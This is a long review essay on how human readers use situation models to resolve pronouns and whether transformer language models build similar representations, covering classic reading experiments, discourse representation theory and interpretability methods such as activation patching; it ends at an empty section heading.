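# Situation models in pronoun interpretation, and whether language models build them

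## Situation models, pronouns and how a transformer reads

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of the state of affairs a text describes, as distinct from its wording. Since the early 1980s, many psychologists have held that readers build such a model as they read, revise it when the text reports something new, and consult it when they interpret a pronoun. Researchers now ask whether language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words, build them too. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, looked for signs of situation models inside one such program. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies the term to a language model's representation of the agents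 and events in a story.

An example from the Yamakoshi study shows what readers would use a situation model for. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", readers take "he" to be Paul. If the last word is "available" instead, they take "he" to be George.

Knowledge about calling, rather than grammar, explains the switch between Paul and George. "He" fits both names, and the two sentences have the same structure. (If Paul had tried to call Susan, gender alone would have settled who "she" was in "she wasn't available.") In Yamakoshi and colleagues' analysis, "tried" makes Paul's action an attempt, which can succeed or fail, so his success is an open question. George, the person being called, may be free or busy, so his availability is an open question too. George attempted nothing, and Paul is available because he is placing the call, so neither George's success nor Paul's availability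 is in question. "But" then signals that things did not go as hoped, and the final adjective fits only one of the two men.

So the reader has to combine a verb phrase near the start of the sentence with an adjective at the end, using the unstated facts that a call needs somebody to answer it and that people are sometimes out. The reader also knows a lot about calls that doesn't help here, such as what a ringing phone sounds like, and has to find the relevant facts without being told to look for them.

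Computer scientists call a pair like this a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who wrote a well-known early example. In one version, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern collected such pairs in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test. The sentences in each pair differ in only one or two words, and the right answer is obvious to a human reader.

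Most pronouns are easier than this. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, list many cues that help a reader find the antecedent, the earlier expression that shares its referent with the pronoun. The plainest are gender and number. Readers also favour a person whom the sentence mentions early, or one who has the same grammatical role as the pronoun. Some verbs bias the choice too. After "John praised Chris because he", readers lean towards Chris, because the reason for praise usually lies in the person praised. Readers also consider plausibility. If Scott watches Henry fall down some stairs and "he" then runs for a doctor, the runner is probably Scott, since someone who has just fallen down stairs is unlikely to run. A reader or a program can therefore get many pronouns right without representing any situation. The Winograd pairs matter so much to this subject because they balance out most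 of the simpler cues.

### Wording, textbase and situation

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists treated comprehension as storing a representation of the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, credit two 1983 books with changing this. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird wrote about "mental models" in one, and the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch wrote about "situation models" in the other. Van Dijk and Kintsch, as quoted by Gernsbacher, define the situation model as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about.

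Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, had already described how a reader builds a text base (later authors write "textbase"). The 1983 account kept the text base and added the situation model. With the surface code, that makes three levels of representation. The surface code is the exact wording, most of which readers lose after a clause or so, according to Graesser and Zwaan. The textbase keeps the meaning of what the text states, as a network of simple propositions. The situation model combines that content with what the reader already knows.

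For the sentence about Paul, the textbase would contain that Paul tried to call George and that somebody was unavailable. The situation model would contain that Paul did not reach George and probably still has something to tell him.

Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the difference with a passage on the heart, which explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through openings in the walls "that separate them", and that these openings are valves. A reader with a good textbase can repeat this and say that the passage was about valves. To work out what would happen if a valve leaked, the reader needs something more like a diagram, with two halves that each have an upper chamber, a lower chamber and a one-way valve between them. The reader gets only part of that diagram from the passage and has to fill in the rest from memory.

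The levels are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Kintsch and Rawson include identifying a pronoun's referent among the inferences a reader needs for a coherent textbase, so on their account the "them" in the heart passage belongs to the textbase. But a reader can't identify the referent of "he" in the sentence about Paul without thinking about the situation, so the textbase seems to depend on the situation model, which is supposed to be built on it. Kintsch and Rawson say they use the levels as names for kinds of information, and don't claim that the mind stores them separately.

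Evidence for the third level comes from a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky review. Some participants heard "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later recognition test, they often wrongly accepted a version that ended in "beneath it". Other participants heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made the corresponding mistake. Changing "them" to "it" alters the wording and the textbase in the same way in both cases. But a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, whereas a fish that swims under turtles beside a log need not. Participants mostly confused the two versions only when both described the same situation.

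*The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) reports an experiment that distinguishes the two kinds of memory. Twenty people heard descriptions of objects on a table, such as "the spoon is to the left of the knife" and "the plate is to the right of the knife." Half the descriptions fitted only one layout. In the other half, one changed word ("the plate is to the right of the *spoon*") made two layouts possible. In a surprise test afterwards, people ranked four descriptions by how closely they resembled the one they had heard. One used the original words, another described the same layout but included a sentence that a listener could only have inferred, and the other two described different layouts.

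| | One layout possible | Two layouts possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked both fitting descriptions above the wrong ones | 88% | 58% |
| Ranked the original wording above the inferred version | 68% | 88% |

People remembered the layout better when the description fit only one layout, and the wording better when it fit two. Johnson-Laird concludes that listeners build a model when they can and fall back on something close to the words when the description is ambiguous. This crossover would be hard to explain if people stored only the text. Both experiments test memory after the fact, so neither shows that readers have the model ready when they reach a pronoun. To test that, psychologists measured reading times.

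A situation model differs from a schema, which is general knowledge about a type of situation. Zwaan and Radvansky compare what everyone knows about restaurants with a representation of one particular lunch at Chez Pierre. Language models have clearly absorbed a great deal of general knowledge, but whether they also represent a particular lunch and its guests is a separate question.

### What the model contains and when it changes

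Johnson-Laird wrote in 1983 that a model of a football game would need a sequence of events at various places, causal relations between them, and players with intentions. Zwaan, Langston and Graesser turned this sort of list into a theory in 1995, the event-indexing model. It takes events as the building blocks, and it has readers index each new event on five dimensions:

- time: whether the event belongs to the same stretch of time as the last one
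- space: whether it happens in the same place
- causation: whether something earlier brought it about
- intention: whether it serves a goal that a character already has
- protagonist: whether it involves somebody already in the story

The more of these an event shares with the model so far, the more easily the reader fits it in.

Zwaan and Radvansky work through a short story. From "Peter took the elevator to the fifth floor", the reader sets up a token, or mental entry, for a male person called Peter and infers that he is in a building. In the next sentence, which begins "He went to talk to", Peter goes to see his professor. The reader looks for the pronoun's referent in the existing model, where Peter is the only candidate. "Went to" suggests a goal. Because the tense stays the same and the text mentions no new place, the reader assumes the same time and building. The reader also sets up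 a token for the professor and probably infers that Peter is a student, which the text has not mentioned. Later Peter knocks and the professor looks up, and the reader infers that the knock caused the professor to look up. Zwaan and Radvansky use the term "updating" for merging the current clause into the model of everything before it.

Researchers disagree about how much of a situation model changes in an update. *Construction or updating?* contrasts the event-indexing model, in which the reader revises only the dimension that has shifted, with event segmentation theory, in which the reader replaces the whole model at each event boundary. Some researchers think readers revise single dimensions within an event and replace the whole model at its boundaries. The five dimensions also don't carry equal weight. Zwaan and Radvansky found plenty of evidence that readers track protagonists, but no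 strong evidence that they track space unless asked to.

Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain represents situation models. Some have pointed to the default network, a set of brain regions that integrates information over long stretches of both speech and film. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) calls for re-examining that evidence, because several specialised systems working together might build the situation model instead. Since there is no agreed neural account to compare a language model with, any comparison has to be based on what the representation does.

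### Discourse referents

Linguists arrived at a similar idea in the early 1980s, when Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently proposed that the meaning of a sentence lies partly in what it adds to a representation of the discourse so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) explains that in Kamp's version, which gives the article its title, this representation has two parts. The first is a set of discourse referents, which are entries for the entities that the text has introduced and that later expressions can refer back to. The second is a list of conditions, which record what the text has said about those entities.

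Take the two-sentence text "A woman bought a car. She drove it."

| Stage | Discourse referents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| After "A woman bought a car." | x, y | woman(x), car(y), bought(x, y) |
| "She drove it" added, pronouns still open | x, y, v, w | woman(x), car(y), bought(x, y), drove(v, w) |
| Pronouns attached | x, y, v, w | the same, with v = x and w = y |

"A woman" and "a car" open new entries, x and y, and the verb adds a condition relating them. The pronouns in the second sentence add entries v and w, which are incomplete until each attaches to an existing entry. "She" attaches to x and "it" to y. The result is equivalent to a representation with only x and y, in which x bought y and x drove y. It is true if there is a woman and a car for which every condition holds.

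The pronoun attaches to an entry in the representation, not to a word on the page. The difference shows up under negation. After "Pedro doesn't own a donkey", one can't go on with "It is grey" and mean the donkey, even though the previous sentence contains the word "donkey". In Kamp's theory, the negation encloses a smaller representation. The donkey's entry exists only inside that representation, so a pronoun outside it can't attach to the entry.

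The theory specifies which entries a pronoun can refer to, but not always which one to choose. "Paul tried to call George" creates two entries, "he" can refer to either, and the formal rules don't rank them. The choice has to come from knowledge about the situation. Discourse referents represent the people and things in a situation model, but a system could keep track of them all without knowing anything about telephones.

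### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector at every position and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts one of the resulting vectors into probabilities for the word it has to predict.

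A layer has two main parts. One of them, a small network known as the MLP, works on each position separately. The other part is attention, and only attention moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads that work side by side, and Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, set out what one of them does. From the vector at each position the head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Suppose the head is gathering information for position *j*. It multiplies the query at *j* with the key at each position *i* that it may look at, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the average of the values, according to those weights:

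$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns scores into weights. After one more multiplication, the head adds the result to the residual stream at position *j*. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. For example, a head useful for pronouns might produce a query at "she" that matches the key at "woman", so that the value from "woman" is added to the residual stream at "she".

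The sum in the formula runs from the first token to position *j* because the formula describes a causal model, the type behind today's chatbots. A causal model processes text from left to right and learns to predict the next token. In a masked model, the sum runs over the whole text, and the model learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known masked model, and ALBERT, the main one in the Yamakoshi study, is related to it. Dang and colleagues use causal models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families.

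The difference is large for the sentence about Paul. In a masked model, information from "available" can reach the position of "he", so the vector there can come to reflect that "he" is George. A causal model computes the vectors at "he" from only the words up to that point, and later words don't change them. But at "available", or at any later token, its attention heads can draw on "Paul", "George", "tried" and "he" together, and the model can work out there who was unavailable. If somebody adds "The person who wasn't available was", the model can use all of those positions to choose a name.

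A human reader updates a situation model by changing the existing one. A causal transformer can only add new vectors after the old ones, so it has two possible ways to handle a changing story. In incremental tracking, it works out the new situation as each event arrives and stores the result at that event's position. In query-time retrieval, it leaves each fact where it appeared in the text and combines the relevant facts only when a question or pronoun requires them. Both methods may produce the same answers.

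### Probes, interchange interventions and path patching

Researchers tell such possibilities apart by examining the activations, the vectors that a model computes on its way to an answer. The least invasive tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a given fact from the activations. One could run a causal model on a few thousand sentences like the one about Paul, save the vector at the last word of each, and train a probe to predict from that vector alone whether "he" is the caller or the person called. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vector contains that information, though the model may not use it.

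An interchange intervention tests for use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, lets the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. Many papers call the same procedure activation patching. With the pair about Paul, one could run the model on the "successful" sentence, swap in the vector that the word "tried" had in the "available" sentence, and see whether the answer moves from Paul towards George. Both sentences contain the same word at that position, so any difference between the two vectors must have come from the changed word at the end. (This works in a masked model. In a causal one, the vectors at "tried" would be identical.)

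Yamakoshi and colleagues hide the pronoun, have the model score each name in its place, and express the swap's effect as an odds ratio. In an invented example, if the model favours Paul by four to one before the swap and George by two to one after it, the ratio is 4 divided by ½, or 8. A swap that makes no difference gives a ratio of 1.

One problem with the method is that changing one component also affects later ones. If swapping the output of a head in layer 10 alters the answer, that head may have affected the answer directly or passed information to a head in layer 20 that did. Path patching distinguishes these cases by making the same swap while holding later components at their values from the original run, so that only the direct effect on the output remains. Dang and colleagues use it on prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model tends to continue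 with "them". They take a head's output from a run in which Mary has a bike instead of a sister, insert it into the original run with the later components held fixed, and check whether the probability of "them" falls. If it does, the head contributes directly to the choice of pronoun. If it falls only when the later components are allowed to change, the head works through them, and the researcher looks for the ones it feeds. Continuing this search far enough yields a circuit, the set of components and connections causally responsible for the behaviour.

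## Human experiments: pronouns and the described situation

A reader could find a pronoun's antecedent without a situation model, by searching back through memory of the text. *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) examines how distance affects such a search. Readers were quicker when the antecedent was in the sentence just before than when it was further back, for both pronouns and noun phrases.

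Zwaan and Radvansky describe a repeated name penalty: when a story is already about Peter and no one else, readers find a sentence harder if it calls him "Peter" again than if it calls him "he". This is hard to explain if readers only search the text for matching words, because a name should be easier to match than a pronoun. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that readers take a full name as a cue to introduce somebody new, and a pronoun as a cue to continue with the person they have in mind.

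Still, the distance effect is real, and it's hard to separate from the effect of the situation because things that are close together in a story are usually close together in the text. The main experiments of the 1980s separated the two with pairs of passages that had almost the same wording. One detail changed the situation, but the antecedent was equally far back in both versions. If readers had more trouble accessing the antecedent in one version, distance in the text couldn't be the reason.

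### When a scene is over

In a 1983 study, Anne Anderson, Simon Garrod and Anthony Sanford varied how much time passes in a story. The experiments come from a doctoral thesis at Glasgow, and Anderson (1982) describes them in full in *Text comprehension*. Twenty students first estimated how long familiar events last, such as a visit to the cinema, which they put at between half an hour and three hours. Anderson then wrote short passages about these events. In the cinema passage, Jenny and Tom are bored by a film, and the projectionist has to keep changing reels. The fourth line is either "Ten minutes later the film was forgotten" or "Seven hours later the film was forgotten."

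After seven hours the show must be over. Jenny and Tom are still part of the story, but the projectionist belongs to the cinema, so a reader who follows the situation should stop keeping him in mind. Earlier experimenters had made characters harder to refer to by introducing a new topic, an effect that a theory about the text can easily explain. This text introduces no new topic, only a longer stretch of time.

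Forty-three students added a line of their own to each passage. The percentages are shares of all the continuations they could have written.

| Continuations that mention | After a short time shift | After a long time shift |
|---|---|---|
| The main character | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| The main character, by pronoun | 12.6% | 27.3% |
| The character tied to the scene | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| The character tied to the scene, by pronoun | 5.9% | 3.1% |

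The long shift nearly halved mentions of people like the projectionist but did not reduce mentions of people like Jenny and Tom. However, this task measures whom people choose to write about, which may differ from whom they can easily identify when they read a pronoun.

Anderson also timed 40 students as they read such passages one line at a time. In one passage, Mrs Grey is on a bus and the conductor collects the fares. The story then skips ahead ten minutes or ten hours, depending on the version, and says that "she" or "he" hates the old bus. The pronoun's gender identifies the person, so any delay in reading should come from the effort of retrieving that person from memory.

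Readers took 1,795 milliseconds to read the line with the long time shift, against 1,697 for the short one. Anderson considered whether they were just reacting to a bigger number, but the difference in hours had almost no correlation (0.07) with the size of the delay. The delay depended on whether the event could still be going on, as an operation could be after seven hours but a film could not.

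Readers also reached the main character faster than the conductor, although Mrs Grey's name was a line further back, which counts against a search ordered only by distance. The result most relevant to pronouns was weaker. Sentences about the conductor and his counterparts took longer after a long shift, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Questions about these characters showed the expected pattern more clearly, but it still wasn't reliable on the strictest test, which generalises over readers and passages at once.

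Anderson noticed that the pronoun delay was smallest for characters everybody expects in the scene, and ran a second experiment to check this. When asked who would appear in a trial, 45 of 48 people had mentioned a judge and only two a clerk of court. Pronoun sentences were slower after a long time shift for unexpected characters like the clerk, but not reliably slower for expected ones like the judge. Anderson treats the conclusion as tentative because the overall interaction was only a trend and time estimates had been collected for just 11 of the 32 passages.

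The main characters also had an advantage unrelated to scenes, because they came first and had names, while the others had only job titles. Zwaan and Radvansky cite later work by Garrod and Sanford suggesting that readers keep a named character more available than one with a role label. This could explain why Mrs Grey is more available than the conductor, but not why the same conductor is less available after ten hours in the story than after ten minutes, if he is. Varma and Janssen returned to the question in 2019 with texts that vary both elapsed time and spatial distance, and Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, have since tested language models on those texts.

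### Objects and rooms

A character can leave an object behind, much as he can leave a scene. In *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) had people read about John, who either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. The two versions have the same propositional structure, so their textbases are equivalent. The story then keeps referring to John with pronouns and doesn't mention the sweatshirt again. John wears the sweatshirt on his jog in the first version but leaves it behind in the second.

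Two sentences later, the experimenters showed the word "sweatshirt" and asked whether it had appeared in the text. People took longer to answer when John had taken the sweatshirt off. In a third experiment, the story referred back to the sweatshirt, and readers also took longer to read that sentence if John had left it behind. The third experiment matters more for pronouns because ordinary reading involves finding what an expression refers to, not deciding whether a word appeared earlier.

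These results show that an object's availability depends on something besides the order and number of mentions, but they don't show that it depends on distance. Somebody who puts on a sweatshirt before a run may need it during the run, while somebody who takes it off has finished with it. McKoon and Ratcliff, who argue that readers infer much less than situation-model theorists suppose, preferred an explanation like this, in which the object is more salient when the character puts it on.

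*Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow, 1990) describes an experiment by Morrow, Greenspan and Bower (1987) that measured distance more directly. Forty Stanford students memorised the plans of two buildings, each with four rooms and four objects in every room. They then read eight stories in which a character moves around one of the buildings, for example to look for a burglar or to tidy up. After a sentence such as "Wilbur walked from the reception room into the library", the screen showed the names of two objects, and the student decided as quickly as possible whether the objects were in the same room.

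Students answered fastest about objects in the room Wilbur had just entered. They were slower for objects in the room he had left, slower still for those in other rooms in the building, and slowest for those in the other building. This order did not depend on which room was named last. The room he entered, the library, came last in the sentence, but the order was the same when the sentence said that Wilbur walked into one room from another, so that the room he had left came last.

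A later experiment tested a room that the sentence didn't mention. The building was laid out so that anyone going from room A to room C had to pass through room B, and the story said only that the character walked from A into C. Students answered faster about objects in B than about objects in A, even though the sentence mentioned A and not B. They were slower still for another room that was just as close to C. A representation of the sentence alone can't easily explain this result, so readers must have combined the sentence with the floor plan to work out the route. Morrow, Bower and Greenspan (1990), in *Situation-Based Inferences During Narrative Comprehension*, contrast such inferences with text-based ones, which readers apparently leave until later, even when a sentence suggests them.

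The room a character is thinking about can matter more than the room the character is in. In another experiment, the character stood in one room and thought about a job to do in a second, such as painting the walls. Students took 2.18 seconds to answer about objects in the room the character was thinking about, 2.36 about objects in the room where the character was standing, and 2.35 about objects elsewhere. When two characters were moving, students answered faster about objects near the major one (2.46 seconds) than near the minor one (2.62). Wording also affected the size of this advantage, which was a quarter of a second when the sentence mentioned the major character first and only 0.07 seconds when it mentioned the minor one first.

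These tasks don't require readers to interpret a pronoun or any other referring expression. Morrow's earlier work did, using ambiguous noun phrases. When readers are told that John walked past the car and up into the house, and then that "the windows were dirty", they take this to mean the house's windows. If John is still walking past the car on his way to the house, they choose the car's windows, even though the house is again mentioned last. Rinck and Bower later replaced the interruptions with sentences that mentioned an object again, and reading times rose with the number of rooms between the object and the character. Rinck, Williams and colleagues found the same gradient in three more experiments (*Spatial situation models and narrative understanding*, 1996). So the effect replicates well, at least with readers who have learned a floor plan.

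Few people memorise a floor plan before reading a story. Bower and Morrow reply that nobody can know what readers "naturally" understand without testing them, and that giving each person one surprise question would be expensive and noisy. That is fair, but the test itself can change how people read. *Mental Models and Narrative Comprehension* (Wilson, Rinck and colleagues, 1993) compared questions that named two objects with questions that named an object and the protagonist. Readers built detailed situation models only when the protagonist questions were included. Bower and Morrow co-wrote this paper, which qualifies their laboratory's earlier result. The original 1987 experiment had included occasional questions about the protagonist to make readers keep track of him.

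The room experiments therefore show that people can follow a character through a remembered space and that doing so changes what they can quickly refer to, but they are poor evidence that people do this when reading for pleasure.

### Pronouns with no matching antecedent

The experiments on time shifts, the sweatshirt and the rooms do not fully rule out text search, because readers already had a word for the person or object they had to find, either from the text or, in the room experiments, from the floor plan. A defender of text search could argue that readers keep these words in memory and give each one a weight. Knowledge about cinemas would lower the weight of "projectionist" after a long time shift, but the pronoun would still pick out a word. Ruling this out requires a pronoun for which the text offers no suitable word.

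Gernsbacher (1991), in *Comprehending conceptual anaphors*, studied pronouns of this kind. They are plural although their only possible antecedent is singular, and she identified three situations in which people use them:

- for things that people usually have several of, as in "I need a plate. Where do you keep them?"
- for a type of thing, as when somebody orders a frozen margarita and adds "I just love them"
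- for the members of a group, as when somebody's sister goes to work for IBM and "they" make her a good offer

In "I need a plate. Where do you keep them?", the speaker needs one plate, but "them" refers to all the plates in the house, which no expression in the text describes. The reader has to know that kitchens contain stacks of plates. After "I need an iron", the natural question is "Where do you keep it?", because most households have only one. The two requests have the same grammar, so the choice between "them" and "it" has to come from knowledge about what households contain.

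*Experiment 1 Materials (Conceptual Anaphor Stimuli)* lists Gernsbacher's test sentences, which include a control for the possibility that readers are just tolerant of "they". In one set, either a church or its minister pays for an advertisement, and the next sentence begins with a plural or a singular pronoun. "They" could refer to the church's many members, but the minister is one man. If readers accepted any plural, they would accept it equally after both. Gernsbacher found that readers preferred the plural when the first sentence brought several things or people to mind, and in those cases also read it faster than the grammatically correct singular.

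Jane Oakhill, Alan Garnham and colleagues followed this up in *How natural are conceptual anaphors?* (1992). People rated such sentences as more natural than ones where neither the wording nor the situation offered a plausible antecedent. In another experiment, people decided whether each second sentence was a sensible continuation, and they quickly accepted the ones the first group had found natural. Oakhill and colleagues point out that a pronoun can be easy to understand and still take some extra work, so these two experiments don't show that building a referent is effortless.

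Pronouns like these are the strongest evidence that readers consult the situation, because the text contains no antecedent for them and the reader has to infer the plates.

A text-based account could still explain some of these results. "They" is so common for a company or a church, especially in British English, that readers may have learned it as a fact about those nouns. And because "plate" names the right kind of thing, a reader could get from "plate" to "plates" without picturing a kitchen, though that doesn't explain why "iron" behaves differently.

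Wording matters in other cases, however. The linguist Barbara Partee pointed out that a speaker who says somebody dropped ten marbles and found all but one can add that "it" is probably under the sofa. If the speaker says instead that they found nine of the ten, "it" sounds wrong. The situation is the same in both cases, but only the first wording mentions the missing marble. So whether a pronoun can refer to something in the situation also depends on how the text introduced it.

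In 1995, Garnham, Oakhill and colleagues found that Spanish and French readers use the gender of a noun to interpret a pronoun even when the noun names a lifeless object. This gender is a property of the word, not the object, so these readers, too, must have kept some record of the wording. In a translation study reported by Zwaan and Radvansky, each text contained a pronoun that referred back to an object or an abstract concept, such as "elle" for a Catholic tradition. Fluent students of French correctly wrote "it" 90% of the time, while less fluent students wrote "he" or "she" 63% of the time. Zwaan and Radvansky take this as a sign that the fluent students were building situation models, but a student could also get "it" right by using its gender to link "elle" to a feminine noun in the previous sentence, which requires only a textbase.

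### Verbs that suggest a cause

In *Implicit Causality in Verbs* (1974), Catherine Garvey and Alfonso Caramazza described the bias of verbs such as "praised". The bias can favour either person. People usually complete "John blamed Bill because he" with something Bill did, and "John apologised to Bill because he" with something John did.

The verb only creates an expectation, and the rest of the sentence can overturn it. In "John blamed Bill because he needed a scapegoat", "he" is John. Caramazza and colleagues showed in 1977 that people name the pronoun's referent faster when the rest of the sentence agrees with the verb's bias. This held even when one character was a man and the other a woman, so that the pronoun's gender alone identified the referent.

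Researchers then disagreed about when the bias takes effect. Some argued that the verb immediately draws attention to one of the two people, so that person is already prominent when the reader reaches the pronoun. Others argued that the bias matters only at the end, when the reader connects the two clauses. Garnham and colleagues (1996) tested how quickly people recognised the characters' names at different points in the sentence, and found mostly late effects. Stewart, Pickering and Sanford (2000) showed sentences in two parts, with the break just after the pronoun. Reading slowed only in the second part, which also suggested a late effect.

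When a sentence is shown in parts with a break after the pronoun, a brief delay is easy to miss because the reading time covers the whole first part. Koornneef and van Berkum (2006) measured Dutch readers' reading times word by word and also tracked their eye movements. Their sentences had a man and a woman, so "he" or "she" could immediately conflict with the verb's bias. Readers slowed down within a few words of a conflicting pronoun, well before the end of the sentence. In 2010, Pyykkönen and Järvikivi found that Finnish listeners looked more at a picture of the favoured person soon after the verb, before they had heard a pronoun or even "because". The evidence now favours the view that the bias acts early, although the bias may well matter again at the end of the sentence.

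An early effect doesn't have to come from a situation model. A reader who has seen many sentences with "blamed" might have learned that the person named second is usually mentioned next. The completions that go against the bias are more informative, because the reader has to work out who would need a scapegoat, much as they have to work out who wasn't available in the sentence about Paul and George.

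### Revising a model or starting again

If readers do keep a situation model, they need a way to update it. The event-indexing model describes incremental updating, in which readers revise only what has shifted. The event segmentation theory of Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues describes global updating, in which readers replace the whole model at an event boundary.

The two accounts make different predictions about the parts of a situation that stay the same. Suppose a character walks into another building. If readers update only the location, the other people in the story should be as easy to retrieve from memory as before. If readers build a new model, everything from the old one should become harder to retrieve.

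Bailey and Zacks tested global updating in 2015 by interrupting stories with recognition questions after a change of character or place. A change in either one slowed answers about both, as global updating predicts. Older adults showed the pattern more strongly than younger ones. However, any change might take effort and so slow the next task, whether or not the reader has dropped the old model.

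In 2012, Kurby and Zacks tested for incremental and global updating in the same study. People typed their thoughts while they read a long narrative, and afterwards marked where one event ended and another began. The researchers coded each comment for whether it mentioned any of six dimensions of the situation (characters, objects, space, time, goals and causes). Readers commented more on a dimension when it had just changed, even when the analysis controlled for event boundaries, which supports incremental updating. They also commented more on the dimensions at the start of a new event, even when the analysis controlled for changes in those dimensions, which supports global updating. Typing out one's thoughts is not much like ordinary reading, so the result is better evidence of what readers notice than of how they store it.

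*Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* (2015) reviews behavioural and brain data and concludes that different mechanisms underlie the different forms of updating. Evidence about goals gives some further support for incremental updating. Bower and Morrow report that readers take longer to understand a character's action when the character has more separate goals, as though readers were checking the action against a list. They would have to keep such a list across several events, since a character who wants to buy a present may ride a bus and meet a friend before reaching the shop.

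Time shifts are useful for studying global updating. Speer and Zacks (2005) found that readers tend to see a new event after "an hour later" but not after "a moment later", and that they have more trouble retrieving what came before the longer shift. If readers of Anderson's passages had discarded the whole cinema scene, Jenny and Tom should have faded along with the projectionist, but people wrote about them more after seven hours than after ten minutes. Readers who start a new model seem to carry the main characters into it, so "they" in the next sentence can still refer to Jenny and Tom.

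## Human experiments: shallow reading and rival accounts

By the 1990s, Zwaan and Radvansky report, many researchers treated building a coherent situation model as roughly the same as understanding a text. On that view, readers haven't understood a sentence if they finish it without working out who "he" is. Other psychologists suspected that readers quite often leave pronouns unresolved, with no ill effect. If they are right, a language model that doesn't resolve a pronoun may be reading much as people do.

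### What readers infer without trying

Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff made the case for shallow reading in 1992 with the minimalist hypothesis, which concerns the inferences that readers make automatically, with no special goal. McKoon and Ratcliff allow two kinds. Readers use information that comes to mind easily, from the text or from general knowledge, and they infer whatever they need to make neighbouring statements fit together, which psychologists call local coherence. Anything richer takes a purpose and some effort. Experiments that seemed to show more, they argued, had mostly given people a purpose. (The room experiments, in which students first memorised a floor plan, are open to this objection.)

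Most earlier studies of pronouns assumed that a pronoun automatically leads the reader to one referent. Greene, McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Pronoun resolution and discourse models*, questioned this with nine experiments, which McKoon (1991) describes at length in *First Year Technical Report*. In one of their texts, Mary and John are doing the dishes. Mary accidentally scratches John with a knife, and then "she" drops it on the counter.

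Participants read the words one at a time for 250 milliseconds each, roughly college students' normal reading rate. At some point a test word such as "Mary" or "John" replaced the text, and participants said whether it had been in the text. If "she" brings Mary to mind, people should recognise "Mary" more easily relative to "John" when tested after the pronoun than when tested before it.

The pronoun didn't measurably speed up responses to its referent relative to the other person. Between a test just before the pronoun and one at the end of the sentence, responses slowed by 22 milliseconds for the referent and by 41 for the other person, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. Greene and colleagues got the same result across four experiments with 157 participants, including texts in which the pronoun referred to the person mentioned second.

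Since a null result can just mean that a test is insensitive, they looked for conditions in which the effect would appear. It appeared when they cut each text to its last sentence, roughly doubled the time per word and always asked who had done what. The slower pace and the questions about the pronoun weren't enough by themselves, as the effect was absent again with the full three-sentence texts, in which readers couldn't anticipate the pronoun so easily. Even at the fast pace, readers made some such links. After a story that began with a burglar looking over a garage, the phrase "the criminal" made people quicker to recognise both "burglar" and "garage".

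McKoon's explanation is that Mary and John are equally prominent, so readers link the dropped knife to both of them together and read on. She doesn't think this is typical of reading. Most pronouns in real texts refer to somebody who is already the centre of attention, and she suggests that psychologists had been studying pronouns "outside their natural habitat".

Her report also covers experiments in which only one thing in the text fitted the pronoun. Sam takes up either "hunting deer" or "deer hunting", and thinks that "they" are exciting to track. Here readers did settle the referent. They recognised "deer" about 120 milliseconds faster after this sentence than after one that mentioned bears instead of using a pronoun. How long they took over the pronoun sentence depended on both the wording and the topic:

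| Reading time for the sentence with "they" | Story about hunting | Story about outdoor sports |
|---|---|---|
| "hunting deer" | 1,738 ms | 1,868 ms |
| "deer hunting" | 1,785 ms | 2,117 ms |

The compound "deer hunting" made the deer harder to refer to, but much less so when the whole story was about hunting.

Readers of the dishes story may have identified Mary without the test detecting it. Stewart, Holler and Kidd (2007), in *Shallow processing of ambiguous pronouns*, cite a two-stage account by Rigalleau and colleagues, in which readers automatically link "she" to the only woman and then, if they have a reason to, suppress the other person. A recognition test that compares "Mary" with "John" might detect only the suppression. McKoon had considered a similar objection and found it implausible, because the same test does detect other kinds of reference.

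Eye movements suggest the objection has some merit, though. *Resolution of Null and Overt Pronouns in Catalan* (Bel, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Jennifer Arnold and colleagues in which people listened to short stories about two characters. When only one character matched the pronoun's gender, listeners identified that character quickly. However, Bel and colleagues describe the role of gender as debated. The listeners also had the characters in front of them, so they had less to keep in memory than readers do.

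### The constructionist reply

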